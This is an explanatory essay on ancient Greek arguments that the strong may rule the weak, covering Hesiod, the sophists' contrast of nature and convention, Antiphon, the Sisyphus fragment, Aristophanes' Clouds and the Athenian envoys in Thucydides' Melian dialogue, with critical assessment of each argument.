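# The claim that the strong may rule the weak: Callicles, Thrasymachus and the Athenians at Melos

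## Who said that the strong may rule the weak, and what were they arguing about?

"Might makes right" is a modern slogan for an idea with three famous ancient spokesmen. In a history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys tell the leaders of the small island of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. In a dialogue by the philosopher Plato, an Athenian politician named Callicles claims that nature entitles the better man to rule and to own more. In another of Plato's dialogues, Thrasymachus, a teacher of public speaking, declares that justice is only the advantage of the stronger. The three disagree about a good deal, so this report uses "the doctrine of the stronger" as a loose name for their claims, not for a common theory. Philosophers still discuss these speeches because they raise the question of whether someone who clearly understands how power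 works, and is strong enough to dominate others, has good reason to believe any of these claims.

### The speakers and their authors

The earliest of the three scenes comes from a real event. In the summer of 416 BC, midway through the Peloponnesian War (431–404), Athens sent a fleet against Melos, an island in the southern Aegean. The Melians were colonists from Sparta who had refused to join the Athenian empire and had at first stayed neutral. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides puts the force sent against them at thirty-eight ships and a little over three thousand soldiers. He presents the talks before the fighting as a dialogue and names none of the Athenian speakers.

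It is uncertain whether Thucydides drafted the Melian dialogue soon after the talks or composed it once he knew how the empire had ended. His narrative breaks off in 411, but he says that his subject runs to the fall of Athens in 404, and according to Livius' *Thucydides historian* he seems to have known of events after 400. He was in exile in 416, when the talks took place, and almost certainly did not hear them. Early in the work he explains that he gave his speakers what the occasion called for, while keeping to the general sense of what they had really said. Jenkin's *Thucydides* describes the speeches as a way to explore competing courses of action. The envoys' reasoning is therefore evidence of what an Athenian could argue, but only weak evidence of what Thucydides thought.

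Plato was still a boy when Melos fell. Scholars usually date his *Gorgias*, the dialogue with Callicles, to the 380s BC and his *Republic*, where Thrasymachus appears in Book 1, to the 370s. There is no outside evidence for the exact year of either, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, Plato almost certainly wrote the *Gorgias* first.

Thrasymachus was a real person from Chalcedon, a Greek colony on the Bosporus. By 427 he had made his name in Athens as a teacher of rhetoric and a speechwriter, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)*. Bonazzi (2018), in *Thrasymachos of Chalcedon, Sophist*, adds that he was especially known for stressing appeals to emotion, and that fragments of two of his speeches survive. One probably belongs to the quarrel over the Athenian constitution after 411. The other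 concerns Thessaly, in northern Greece, and in its one surviving line the speaker objects to Greeks becoming the slaves of a Macedonian king. This objection seems at odds with admiration for the strong, but Thrasymachus wrote speeches for others and may not have shared their views. Nobody knows whether the real Thrasymachus held the opinions that Plato gave him.

Callicles is known only from Plato's *Gorgias*, where he is an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions and a friend of the celebrated orator Gorgias. E. R. Dodds, who edited the Greek text in 1959, thought it unlikely, given Plato's habits, that Plato had simply invented him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that it is odd for such a forceful man to have left no other trace. Dodds also suspected that Plato had put something of himself into Callicles, the man he might have become had he never met Socrates.

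That suspicion is not a good reason to think Callicles speaks for Plato. Plato never speaks in his own dialogues, and he sets both Callicles and Thrasymachus against Socrates, who argues for the opposite view. But he lets them argue well, which is some evidence that he took their position seriously.

### Five Greek words

The quarrel centers on a few terms. Several of the ideas behind them already appear in *Works and Days*, a poem of advice that Hesiod composed around 700 BC, but not all of the words do. His word for justice, for example, is the shorter *dike*. Greeks still used the poem as a schoolbook three centuries later.

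**Justice** (*dikaiosyne*) is the virtue of someone who keeps the law, deals fairly and does not take more than his share. Hesiod's everyday example in *Works and Days* is a just man who repays a neighbour with the same measure he borrowed, or a better one if he can. Hesiod counts bribery, perjury, theft, fraud and crooked verdicts as unjust.

***Nomos*** means law, custom or convention, written or unwritten. A grown son in Athens fed his aged parents because a statute required it and because people would have despised him otherwise, and Greeks could call both the statute and the custom *nomos*. The word could convey the full authority of law, or it could suggest that a rule was only a convention. Fifth-century thinkers emphasized the second sense.

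***Physis***, or nature, is what things are and do apart from human agreement. An olive tree bears olives whatever the assembly votes.

*Pleonexia* is the wish to have more. Hesiod's brother Perses is an everyday example. After the two divided their inheritance, Hesiod complains, Perses seized the greater share and flattered the "bribe-swallowing lords" who judged such disputes. The word is ambiguous, since a man may want more than others have or more than he is entitled to. Hesiod distinguishes the two. He praises the rivalry that makes a farmer plough harder when he sees a rich neighbour, and condemns the rivalry that sends men to court after other people's goods. A farmer who has more than his neighbour because he worked harder has wronged nobody. Anyone who wants to defend *pleonexia* will be tempted to argue that certain people are entitled to more than others, and so wrong nobody by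 taking it.

**Happiness** is the usual translation of *eudaimonia*, but it is misleading. Anderson (2024), in *Just Prospering*, a study of the Greek debate about justice, points out that a person could not become *eudaimon* for an afternoon because his team had won. The word describes a life that goes well as a whole, by standards that the person does not simply set for himself. A farmer who reaches old age with full barns, sons to follow him and a good name among his neighbours is *eudaimon*. Anderson prefers to translate the word as "prospering" because the Greek was strongly associated with wealth. The historian Herodotus could use "the *eudaimones*" to mean the rich as opposed to the poor.

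### Why ask whether justice pays?

If a good life includes riches, and justice means leaving other people's riches alone, then being just can conflict with living well. Greek writers accepted that just behaviour was good for other people and for the city, but they asked whether it was good for the just person. Most took it for granted that an ordinary man could usually tell which act was just.

Modern readers often find it slightly disreputable to ask whether justice benefits the just person. Anderson observes that philosophers today mostly accept that acting morally can leave a person worse off, but deny that this weakens the obligation. H. A. Prichard went further in 1912 and argued that it was a mistake to demand that duty be justified by its benefits. Many of the Greek writers, by contrast, would have thought it reason enough to give up justice if someone proved that justice harmed the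 just man and injustice benefited the unjust one. Prichard's objection has some force, since it is doubtful that a man who is honest only when it benefits him is really honest. But it offers little to someone who does not already feel bound by duty. If a ruler whom nobody can punish asks why he should hold back, telling him that he ought to does not answer his question.

Greek ideas of excellence sharpened the problem. Homer's heroes display *arete*, virtue or excellence, by being good at what a noble warrior does: fighting bravely and speaking shrewdly in council. In Plato's *Meno*, the title character, an heir of that tradition, defines a man's virtue as the political skill to help friends and harm enemies without coming to harm himself. If such a man sat on a jury at a friend's trial, Hesiod's justice would require him to follow the law, even if that meant convicting his friend, while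 Meno's virtue would require him to get his friend acquitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the fifth-century argument to this conflict between two inherited and respected standards.

### The hawk and the gift of Zeus

Hesiod gives the classic statement of the view that the three speakers attack, and he also gives a version of their own. In a fable addressed to princes (*Works and Days* 202–212), a hawk carries a speckled nightingale up among the clouds. She cries out, pierced by his talons. He tells her that someone far stronger holds her, that she will go where he takes her, and that he will eat her or let her go as he pleases. He adds that anyone who resists the stronger is a fool, who loses and suffers pain as well as disgrace.

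Hesiod does not answer the hawk directly. He urges Perses to listen to justice and shun violence, and some sixty lines later (276–281) he explains why. Zeus made it a law that fish, beasts and birds should eat one another, because they have no justice, but he gave human beings justice, which is by far the best. Taken together, the two passages mean that the hawk is right about hawks, but that a prince is wrong to take him as a model, because the law for animals does not apply to human beings.

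In *Hesiod's fable of 'The hawk and the nightingale' (Op. 202–212)*, Currie argues that Hesiod probably left out a second act in which the hawk got what he deserved, and rejects the reading that the hawk's speech gives the fable's lesson, that might is right. The evidence for the missing act is late, consisting of a medieval manuscript of the Latin fabulist Phaedrus and a possible allusion in a play by Euripides. The poem itself seems to provide a stronger argument against that reading, because Hesiod uses the same idea elsewhere in it to describe a world about to be destroyed. He foretells that in the last days of the present race of men, children will dishonour their parents, oaths will count for nothing and "strength will be right".

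Hesiod promises the just man entirely material rewards for his restraint. The just city enjoys peace and good harvests, with acorns and honey in its oaks and heavy fleeces on its sheep. The perjurer's descendants sink into obscurity, and sometimes a whole city suffers for one bad man. Anderson draws from this what he calls the Traditional View of Justice, which holds that the gods gave justice to human beings, and that they reward the just and punish the unjust. On this view, the rewards are outward goods such as wealth and reputation, so justice benefits the just person and it is prudent to be just.

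Hesiod admits that his argument for justice depends on the gods enforcing it. In lines 270–273 he says he would not wish to be just himself, or wish it for his son, if the more unjust man were going to come off better, but he trusts that Zeus will not let that happen. Anderson calls this concession the seed of the view's own destruction. From the sixth century on, educated Greeks speculated more and more critically about the gods, and by the second half of the fifth some no longer believed that gods intervened to reward the just and punish the unjust. A reader who accepted Hesiod's condition but not his faith in Zeus could conclude that the clever should be unjust when they can get away with it.

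Philosophers call someone who draws that conclusion an immoralist, meaning a person who denies that there is good reason to be just when injustice is to one's advantage. The label fits Callicles and Thrasymachus only roughly, since Callicles recommends a morality of his own. It fits the Athenian envoys even less well, because they decline to discuss justice and ask the Melians to talk only about what is feasible.

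### Three claims inside one slogan

"Might makes right" can mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The first claim is that powerful cities do in fact rule weaker ones wherever they can. Enough historical examples of powerful cities that held back could refute it. The envoys at Melos make this kind of claim when they appeal to what they call a law of nature, though the word "law" suggests something more than a description.

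The second claim is that when rulers praise obedience as just, the praise serves the rulers. It debunks talk about justice by asking whose interest such talk promotes, and we can test it by looking at who gains when people believe the talk. Thrasymachus' phrase about the advantage of the stronger begins as a claim of this sort, about how governments of every kind make their laws.

The third is the justification that the strong are right to rule the weak and to have more than them. It concerns what ought to happen, so no survey of cities could establish it. Callicles asserts it outright as natural justice, meaning that it is just by nature for the superior to rule the inferior and have more.

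It is easy to slip from one of these to another, and the speeches get much of their force from doing so quickly. Yet a person can consistently accept the description and deplore what it describes, as Hesiod did with his race of iron. Debunking even tends to undermine justification. Someone who holds that "just" is merely the word rulers use for whatever suits them cannot seriously defend their rule as just without explaining what the word means when the strong apply it to themselves.

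## What did the sophists mean by setting nature against convention?

Hesiod could tell a prince not to copy the hawk because he believed that Zeus had given human beings a law of their own. In the second half of the fifth century BC, some Greeks came to think that human beings had made their laws themselves. They began to ask which parts of life hold by convention (*nomos*) and which hold by nature (*physis*). The sophists made the most use of this contrast in their writing. They were professional teachers, many of them travelling from city to city, who taught public speaking and wrote about politics, language and the gods. Protagoras, Gorgias, Prodicus, Hippias, Antiphon and Thrasymachus are the best known. The sophists did not form a school, and they used the contrast in quite different ways.

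### From divine law to human agreement

Early Greek writers often treated *nomos* as something beyond human control. The philosopher Heraclitus, around 500 BC, held that one divine law nourishes all human laws, and the poet Pindar called *nomos* "king of all, mortal and immortal". Nobody could set such a law against nature, since people could change neither. Sophocles' *Antigone*, a tragedy probably from the 440s, uses the word in a different sense. Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury a traitor, and the dead man's sister Antigone defies him in obedience to an unwritten law of the gods. Both of them call Creon's order a *nomos*. If one man's order could be a *nomos* even when it broke the gods' law, then at least some laws were merely human.

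In *Nature and Norms*, a chapter of the Cambridge collection on the sophists, Bett (2023) names two interests that made it easier to think this of all laws: curiosity about foreign customs and a taste for stories about how civilization began. Neither was enough alone. Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks and some Indians how much money they would take to adopt each other's way of treating the dead, and both groups refused at any price. Herodotus concludes that only a madman would mock such customs, where a modern reader would expect him to call them arbitrary, and he quotes Pindar's line with approval.

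Archelaus, a natural philosopher active around 450 BC and reputedly a teacher of Socrates, is the first thinker to whom ancient writers explicitly attribute the contrast. He held that the first humans, like the other animals, came out of mud, and that they later set up leaders, laws, crafts and cities. In his account, justice and shame exist by convention (*nomos*) and not by nature (*physis*). The reports date from centuries later, and nobody knows what he inferred from this.

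Bett suspects that new ideas about religion also did much to change how people saw *nomos*. Prodicus argued that early people, out of gratitude, mistakenly came to worship whatever benefited them. If worship was itself a custom, the laws that people credited to the gods were probably human work too. The surviving fragments cannot confirm this conjecture about the order in which the ideas arose. But it is clear enough that calling a rule *nomos* could now imply that people kept it up out of habit and might drop it. Aristotle later wrote, in a passage that *Justice and Law* (2020) cites, that habit alone gives law its power to command obedience.

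The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nature, in contrast to convention, as a "given" that goes beyond anyone's wishes or beliefs. It treats the contrast as an extension to human affairs of early Greek science, which had looked for permanent principles behind changing phenomena. Medicine suggests that knowing a man's nature helps in judging what is good for him, but not that whatever is natural is good. A doctor had to work within the limits of his patient's constitution, which no law could change, but he did not assume that whatever the body tends towards is healthy, since some bodies tend towards gout.

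It was also hard to say where custom ended and nature began. *Airs, Waters, Places*, a medical treatise of the period, describes a people called the Long-heads, who bound their babies' skulls to lengthen them. According to the treatise, children eventually came to be born long-headed by nature, but fewer were born that way after the custom lapsed.

### One contrast, several morals

Protagoras, the oldest of the famous sophists, saw no conflict between nature and law. In the speech that Plato gives him in the *Protagoras*, early people had crafts but could not live together until each received a share of justice and shame. Even then, he says, nobody becomes just without training from parents, teachers and the city's laws. On this view people are by nature able to become just but need *nomos* (law and custom) to become so, much as a child is born able to speak but still has to learn Greek.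 An unknown writer whom scholars call the Anonymus Iamblichi also held that human nature itself binds people to law.

In the same dialogue, Hippias uses the contrast to attack law. Socrates and Protagoras are about to break off their discussion over the rules of debate, and Hippias begs them to settle the dispute (337c–d). He says that everyone present is a kinsman and fellow citizen by nature, though not by *nomos*, because like is akin to like, whereas *nomos* is a tyrant that forces many things on people against nature. His hearers are Greek intellectuals from several cities, so he may not mean that all human beings are kin. He objects that the laws of different cities make foreigners of people who would otherwise be friends, not that law holds back the strong.

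In a surviving piece of his treatise *On Truth*, Antiphon says that nature equips everyone equally to be Greek or barbarian. We all breathe through the mouth and nostrils, laugh when we are glad, weep in pain, work with our hands and walk on our feet. He adds that Greeks who look down on distant peoples have themselves become barbarians, a play on a word that meant both "foreign" and "uncivilized". Other Greeks, known only because Aristotle wrote against them, argued that slavery was against nature.

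The contrast between nature and convention did not by itself imply a particular moral view. A writer could find equality in nature by looking at what all human bodies share, or rank by looking at differences of strength, as Callicles does.

### Antiphon on breaking the law unseen

Antiphon also wrote the most careful surviving case against keeping the law, in *On Truth*. The work survives as damaged papyri from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt, which scholars began to identify early in the twentieth century. Scholars disagree about whether he was also the Antiphon who organized an oligarchic coup at Athens in 411. Ostwald (1990), in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*, dates the work to around the 420s and detects in it the resentment of upper-class Athenians, whom any citizen could accuse at the end of a term in office.

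Antiphon starts from a definition that many of his contemporaries shared, that justice means not breaking the rules of the city in which one is a citizen. He has customs in mind as well as statutes, since one of his later examples is treating parents well even when they have behaved badly.

He then argues that these rules get their force from agreement, whereas the demands of nature are inborn and inescapable. From this he concludes that the consequences of disobeying them also differ. A man who breaks an agreed rule suffers punishment and shame only if other parties to the agreement see him. A man who tries to violate his own nature suffers equally whether or not anyone sees him, because the harm is real and does not depend on opinion. For example, a man who eats meat forbidden by local custom is in trouble only if a neighbour notices, but a man who eats rotten meat will get sick even if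 he is alone.

So a person uses justice to his best advantage if he respects the laws in front of witnesses and the demands of nature when he is alone.

Antiphon thinks that most of what the law counts as just is hostile to nature. There are rules for what the eyes may see, the ears hear, the tongue say and the hands do, for where the feet may go, and even for what the mind may desire. He holds that what these rules forbid is no less natural than what they command. He says that the benefits law provides are fetters on nature, while those nature provides are free. His examples of people who follow such rules are those who defend themselves but never attack, those who are kind to unkind parents, and those who let an opponent in a lawsuit swear an oath without swearing one themselves. He thinks they accept more pain and less pleasure than they need to.

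Antiphon agrees that obedience would be worthwhile if the laws protected the people who submit to them and punished those who don't. He denies that they do, even though the same rules are supposed to restrain everyone. The law does not stop an attack as it happens. Afterwards the victim has to persuade a court that he suffered, and the attacker has the same chance to persuade it that nothing happened. Anderson points out that this reverses Hesiod's concession that he would give up justice if Zeus stopped enforcing it. Hesiod trusts that Zeus will not stop, whereas Antiphon would recommend justice if the laws enforced it, but sees no sign that they can.

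The argument is strong against anyone who holds that justice benefits a person only through outside rewards and penalties, but it has two weaknesses. First, Antiphon advises respecting the laws in public because lawbreakers risk punishment there. If that fear restrains his reader, it also restrains the reader's enemies, so the laws protect people more than he admits. Second, he moves too quickly from needs to wants. Air and food are necessary in his sense because anyone who goes without them will die, whether or not anyone is watching, but a neighbour's field is not necessary in this way. The example of rotten meat shows that some mistakes cause natural harm even without witnesses, but it does not show that a man suffers such harm by leaving the field alone.

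### Rules that contradict each other

A separate papyrus fragment, which may come from another book of the treatise, contains a different attack. People think it just to testify truthfully, and also just not to wrong anyone who has not wronged you. But if a witness tells the truth against a man who has never harmed him, and the man loses his property or his life as a result, the witness has wronged someone who did not wrong him. He has also made an enemy he must guard against for the rest of his life. Antiphon concludes that the two principles cannot both be just. He extends the point to judges and arbitrators, whose decisions always help one party and hurt the other.

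Anderson takes this to mean that the whole system of justice is inconsistent, perhaps because different people made the rules at different times for unconnected reasons. But the argument depends on counting every harm as a wrong. A defender of the courts would reply that a thief convicted on true evidence has been harmed but not wronged. Antiphon could answer that his opening definition makes a wrong a breach of the city's rules, so a defender who wants to say which harms people deserve needs some standard beyond the rules. That is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that justice is only keeping the law, but it gives no reason to think that injustice benefits the person who commits it.

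### Advice or diagnosis?

Scholars have disagreed for a century about what Antiphon wanted his readers to do. In the 1920s Salomo Luria thought he was an anarchist. Jonathan Barnes found no moral or political recommendations in the work. In Barnes's reading, Antiphon states as a fact that secret lawbreaking benefits the lawbreaker, but does not urge anyone to break the law. Ostwald's view is close to Barnes's, but he thinks the language is too heated for a neutral observer. He notes that Antiphon speaks of advantages that come from the laws as well as from nature, and suggests that Antiphon wanted to help people weigh one against the other.

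The anonymous Oxford thesis *Antiphon the Sophist's Critique of Law* goes further and argues that Antiphon was exposing bad legislation. It relies partly on *On Concord*, another work under Antiphon's name, which praises self-control and condemns lawlessness as the worst thing that can happen to people. Some scholars have concluded from the difference between the two works that there were two Antiphons, so this evidence can support either side.

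Anderson finds Barnes's distinction "churlish" because Antiphon's whole inquiry concerns what benefits and harms us. If a writer proves to people who want to live well that a policy will make them live better, Anderson argues, he does not need to add that they should adopt it. This seems right about the effect on Greek readers, most of whom took their own advantage as a reason to act. It is less decisive about Antiphon's intentions, because a critic who wants better laws might also begin by showing that the present ones reward the people who break them.

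Even on Anderson's reading, the advice is cautious. Antiphon says that most just things are hostile to nature, which leaves some that are not, and a prudent man will remember that secret crimes can come to light. In the legible parts of *On Truth*, Antiphon does not mention the strong or say that anyone is entitled to rule, and the thesis is right that he never describes human nature as greedy for more than others have. His advice could suit a weak man who wants the law to leave him alone.

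### The man who invented the gods

Antiphon leaves the gods out of his calculation, while the so-called Sisyphus fragment explains how people came to include them. The fragment is a speech of forty-two lines of verse, probably from a play, and the speaker seems to have been Sisyphus, the legendary trickster. Ancient writers credited it sometimes to Euripides and sometimes to Critias, a relative of Plato.

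The speaker describes three stages. Human life was at first disordered and beastly, a "servant of strength", with no prize for the good and no punishment for the wicked. Then people set up laws to punish wrongdoers, so that justice would be a tyrant and keep violence as her slave. (Hippias complained that law was a tyrant, but this speaker presents its tyranny as the cure.) The laws stopped open crime, but people still committed crimes in secret. Finally, a clever man invented the fear of the gods. He told people of an immortal being who hears and sees everything they say and do, so that they would be afraid even to plan a crime in secret. The speaker calls this the "sweetest of lessons" and also a false account, but says it ended lawlessness.

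This is Hesiod backwards. In *Works and Days* Zeus gives people justice, while here people invent justice and then need to invent Zeus.

A numerical example, which is not in the Greek text, shows the effect on a would-be thief. Suppose a man can steal goods worth 10, and the penalty if he is caught is 20. If he believes that a god sees everything and will certainly punish him, he expects to lose 10 by stealing. If he believes that only his neighbours can catch him, and that they catch one thief in four, the expected penalty is 20 × ¼ = 5, and he expects to gain 5. Only the chance of punishment differs between the two cases, so a man who learns that the all-seeing god is a fiction has a reason to steal that his pious neighbour lacks.

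But if everyone learns it, the second stage returns and everyone is worse off. Anderson infers that, on the fragment's account, a few educated people could profit from secret injustice while fear keeps everyone else honest, and he thinks its author would have approved, though he admits that this goes beyond the text. Other scholars stress that the speaker praises the inventor as clever and wise, and compare his story to the useful falsehood that Plato's Socrates proposes for his ideal city. Bett sees no way to settle the matter, since a character in a play need not hold a consistent doctrine. The two readings are less opposed than they look, because a society can benefit from a belief while each person who privately rejects it benefits because others still hold it. Unlike Antiphon, the speaker thinks law can protect people, provided they believe something untrue.

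### Roosters on stage

Aristophanes brought these ideas to a mass audience in the *Clouds*, a comedy first staged in 423 and later revised. Strepsiades, an old man in debt, sends his son Pheidippides to a school run by Socrates to learn how to win unjust cases. Two arguments appear as characters and compete to teach him. The Wrong Argument denies that justice exists, and when its opponent protests, it asks how Zeus escaped destruction after he put his own father in chains (904–906). If the king of the gods went unpunished, nobody can rely on the gods to punish injustice.

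The Wrong Argument then offers the boy a life of pleasure governed by "the necessities of nature" (1075). It tells him to enjoy himself and think nothing shameful (1078). If a husband catches him in bed with his wife, he should say that even Zeus cannot resist women, so a mortal cannot be expected to.

Once taught, Pheidippides beats his father, Strepsiades, after a quarrel over Euripides. He defends himself by asking whether the man who first made the law against it was not a man "just like you and me" (1421–1424). If that man could persuade people to accept his law, Pheidippides can propose a new one that lets sons beat their fathers in return. He adds that roosters fight their fathers, and asks how roosters differ from people, except that they do not write laws (1427–1429). Strepsiades asks why his son does not eat dung and sleep on a perch, if he wants to imitate roosters.

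A comic poet's version of an argument is good evidence of what a large Athenian audience could recognize but poor evidence of what the sophists themselves said, so perhaps no sophist ever defended beating his father. Anderson also thinks the joke contains a serious method. Someone who believes that God laid down a rule will need to hear both that people made it and that it does not suit creatures like us. Animals have no laws, so they seem to offer evidence of how creatures behave when no one has taught them rules. He compares the modern reply to people who call homosexuality unnatural, which is that many animal species practise it.

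That reply works because it answers a claim about what happens in nature. Pheidippides goes further and uses the roosters to argue that he may hit his father. The old man's question about the dung shows why this argument fails. Animals do many things, and a person who copies only some of them must have another reason for choosing those.

Many of these ideas were circulating in Athens by the time the fleet sailed for Melos. A speaker who wanted to defend the strong could cite animals, whose behaviour human laws had not shaped. He could remind his hearers that people had made the laws, and ask for whose benefit. He could also plead necessity. Ostwald notes that Antiphon, the Wrong Argument and the Athenian envoys at Melos all describe the demands of nature as unavoidable. The adulterer in the *Clouds* uses this as an excuse, but saying that he could not help taking his neighbour's wife does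 not amount to claiming a right to her.

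## What law of nature do the Athenians claim at Melos?

The Athenian envoys at Melos also pleaded necessity, with an army already camped on the island. The Melian leaders kept them away from the popular assembly and had them speak to the magistrates and the few who governed. The envoys guessed that the leaders were afraid the people would find them persuasive. They suggested that neither side make a long speech and that the Melians interrupt whenever they disagreed, so Thucydides sets out the talks like the script of a play. The Melians agreed, but protested that the Athenians had come as judges in their own case. They expected war if they proved that they were in the right and held out, and slavery if they gave in (5.86). The envoys answered that they would end the talks unless the Melians discussed how their city could survive (5.87), and the Melians accepted.

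### "The strong do what they can"

The envoys begin by saying they will not claim that Athens has a right to its empire because it defeated the Persians, or that Melos has wronged Athens, since nobody would believe this (5.89). In return, they ask the Melians not to argue that Melos never joined Sparta's side or harmed Athens. They say both sides know that people decide questions of justice when each side is under equal compulsion (*ise ananke*), and that otherwise the powerful do what is possible and the weak give way.

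The best-known English version is Richard Crawley's 1866 translation, in which the weak "suffer what they must". Crawley added the "must", as the Greek verb means only that the weak accept this.

Many scholars take the remark about equal compulsion to mean that justice exists only between equals, so that Athens could no more wrong Melos than a master could wrong his slave. Bosworth (1993), in *The humanitarian aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, argues instead that the envoys mean cities settle a dispute by justice only when circumstances push both of them to settle. In 425, for example, Sparta badly needed peace because Athens had trapped a Spartan force on the island of Sphacteria. Athens had no such need, so it demanded territory it had lost twenty years before, and the Spartan envoys broke off the talks. By 421 both cities had pressing reasons to stop fighting, and they agreed on terms that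 both could call fair. On this reading, a strong city and a weak one can also deal justly with each other if the same danger threatens both. But Melos could neither threaten Athens nor offer it anything it needed, so Athens was under no pressure to settle.

If Bosworth is right, the envoys are describing when cities discuss justice and leaving open what justice is. A slightly later passage supports him. There the envoys mock the Spartans as the most conspicuous of all the people they know for thinking that whatever suits them is just (5.105.4). This mockery makes sense only if something can suit the Spartans without being just. The envoys therefore seem to have the ordinary idea of justice and to be leaving it out of the conversation.

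The Melians try to bring justice back into the debate as a matter of interest. They say it is useful to everyone that people in danger can appeal to fairness, and that Athens might need to do so if its empire fell (5.90). The envoys reply that they will take that risk. After several more exchanges, the Melians say they trust the gods to give them as good fortune as the Athenians, because they are god-fearing men facing unjust ones (5.104). The envoys answer with their claim about nature.

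### A law that nobody made

The Athenians begin by saying that they expect no less of the gods' favour than the Melians, since nothing they demand or do goes beyond what people believe about the gods and want for themselves (5.105.1). C. F. Smith's translation, in which they do not "expect to fall short", is closer to the Greek than Rex Warner's, in which they have "as much right" to that favour as the Melians, because the Greek has no word for a right here.

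The Athenian envoys then state the principle (5.105.2), which they hold about the gods as a matter of belief (*doxa*) and about men as something they know clearly (*saphos*). The difference matters because the Melians had appealed to the gods, about whom the envoys admit they have only an opinion. They do not say where this opinion comes from, but it recalls the Wrong Argument's appeal in the *Clouds* to the way Zeus treated his father.

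The Athenians' principle is that gods and men always rule wherever they have the power (*hou an krate, archein*), *hypo physeos anankaias*, roughly "under the compulsion of nature". Warner's translation of Thucydides reads "it is a general and necessary law of nature to rule whatever one can", which could be an instruction, like a law to pay one's taxes. Smith writes of gods and men that "by a necessity of their nature wherever they have power they always rule", which can only be a statement about how they behave. Smith's version follows the Greek more closely, because the word for law, *nomos*, does not appear until the next sentence.

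The envoys say that they did not lay down this law (*nomos*) and were not the first to use it. They found it in existence and will leave it to exist forever. Athenians also spoke of "laying down a law" when they passed ordinary legislation, but on the envoys' account nobody enacted this law and nobody can repeal it. Some sophists of the time contrasted human laws with unchangeable nature, whereas the envoys used the word "law" for something they considered unchangeable. Plato's Callicles later uses the phrase "law of nature" explicitly. Hesiod's law for animals came from Zeus and exempted human beings, but the envoys name no lawgiver, and their law applies to gods as well as humans.

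The Athenians add that the Melians, or anyone else with Athens' power, would do the same, and conclude that they have no reason to fear being at a disadvantage with the gods (5.105.3). This conclusion depends only on a prediction about how the gods will act. If the gods rule whatever they can, they are unlikely to punish Athens for doing so, whether or not it is just.

### What follows if the strong always rule?

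Other Athenians had made a similar argument in a debate at Sparta sixteen years earlier, shortly before the war. They said Athens had done nothing surprising or contrary to human ways in accepting an empire it was offered and then refusing to give it up, because honour, fear and advantage, the three strongest motives, had overcome it. They added that Athens was not the first to behave like this, since the stronger had always held down the weaker (1.76.2). Robertson points out in *Nomos y physis* that the Athenians later call this compulsion a law.

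The speakers at Sparta are more willing than the envoys at Melos to talk about merit. They think Athens deserves its empire and, unlike the envoys, claim credit for treating its subjects more justly than its power required (1.76.3).

Hermocrates, a leading politician of Syracuse in Sicily, opposed Athens but held the same view of human nature. In 424 he urged the island's Greek cities to stop fighting one another before the Athenians took advantage of them. He said he did not blame people who wished to rule, only those who were too ready to submit, since it is human nature always to rule those who give way and to guard against those who attack (4.61.5).

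This agrees with the envoys about the strong, but adds that people naturally guard against attackers. If so, the Melians were following nature as much as the Athenians were, and the envoys' principle gives them no reason to surrender. The envoys' real argument for surrender is the number of Athenian ships and soldiers, and they could have made that argument without mentioning nature.

The principle also doesn't give the strong a reason to attack. Suppose an Athenian in the assembly is undecided about the expedition to Melos, and a speaker tells him that powerful cities always rule where they can. Even if every city so far has done so, he still has to decide whether Athens will do it this time, and if enough citizens vote against the fleet, the generalization will have an exception. The principle may help him predict what Sparta would do to Melos if Athens left it alone, and that might persuade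 him to vote for the fleet. But then he would be voting out of worry about Sparta, not because the strong always rule.

It is also hard to tell whether the generalization is true. Bosworth thinks that few contemporaries would have disputed it, and notes that Aristotle, who disapproved of the idea, admitted that most people found despotic rule acceptable between cities. The Melians do not dispute it either. But the envoys say that the strong always rule where they can, and Melos itself seems to be an exception. The Athenian general Nicias ravaged the island in 426 and then left, and it was still independent ten years later, although Athens ruled the sea. The envoys could reply that Athens did not yet have enough ships to spare. But if they gave a reply like this every time a strong city held back, no case could count against their claim, and it would mean only that cities rule where they do.

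### Could the Athenians have done otherwise?

The envoys may be offering an excuse. If nature forces the strong to rule, nobody can blame Athens for doing it. The appeal to honour, fear and advantage at Sparta sounds like the same kind of excuse, since the speakers present the Athenians as overcome by these motives. In a debate of 427 over whether to execute the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted from Athens, Diodotus argued that neither law nor anything else can hold people back when human nature drives them towards something, above all freedom or empire (3.45).

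But the envoys behave as though they have a choice. The Melians offer to stay neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side (5.94). If the envoys were truly unable to hold back, they could only say so, but they give reasons for refusing. They say their subjects would see friendship with Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness and Melian hatred as proof of Athenian power, and would think that any city left independent had kept its freedom because Athens was afraid (5.95–97). They have evidently considered leaving Melos alone and decided that the harm to Athens would be too great.

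A defender could say that the Athenians mean necessity in a weaker sense. Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but any sensible person would to save the ship, and we do not blame the captain. Perhaps Athens had to take Melos in the same way, to keep its empire safe. This is the best version of the excuse, and fear could support it, since Athens had many resentful subjects. Honour and advantage fit it less well, because wanting more glory or revenue is not like being caught in a storm. The captain also did not cause the storm, whereas Athens was in danger largely because it ruled other cities against their will. The excuse works, if at all, only for someone who already accepts that Athens should keep its empire.

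The Athenians also say things that imply they have a choice. The speakers at Sparta claim credit for ruling more justly than they need to, so they must believe that they could have ruled less justly. The envoys at Melos end by recommending that one stand up to equals, defer to superiors and treat inferiors with moderation (5.111.4). They could hardly recommend moderation if nature settled how the strong behave.

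What Athens did after the siege is harder still to excuse. The Melians held out for more than six months, then surrendered unconditionally after Athens sent reinforcements and someone inside the city betrayed it. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the land (5.116). The principle that the strong rule where they can does not explain this treatment, because by then Athens could have ruled the Melians without killing them. The envoys had said that Athens would profit by not destroying them (5.93).

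### The kidnapper's argument

James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian Dialogue*, uses an example by the philosopher G. A. Cohen to explain why many readers find the envoys' reasoning offensive as well as mistaken. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return their child unless they pay him, and that they should therefore pay him. The same argument might be good advice from a friend of the parents, but it discredits the kidnapper because he is the reason they can get their child back only by paying.

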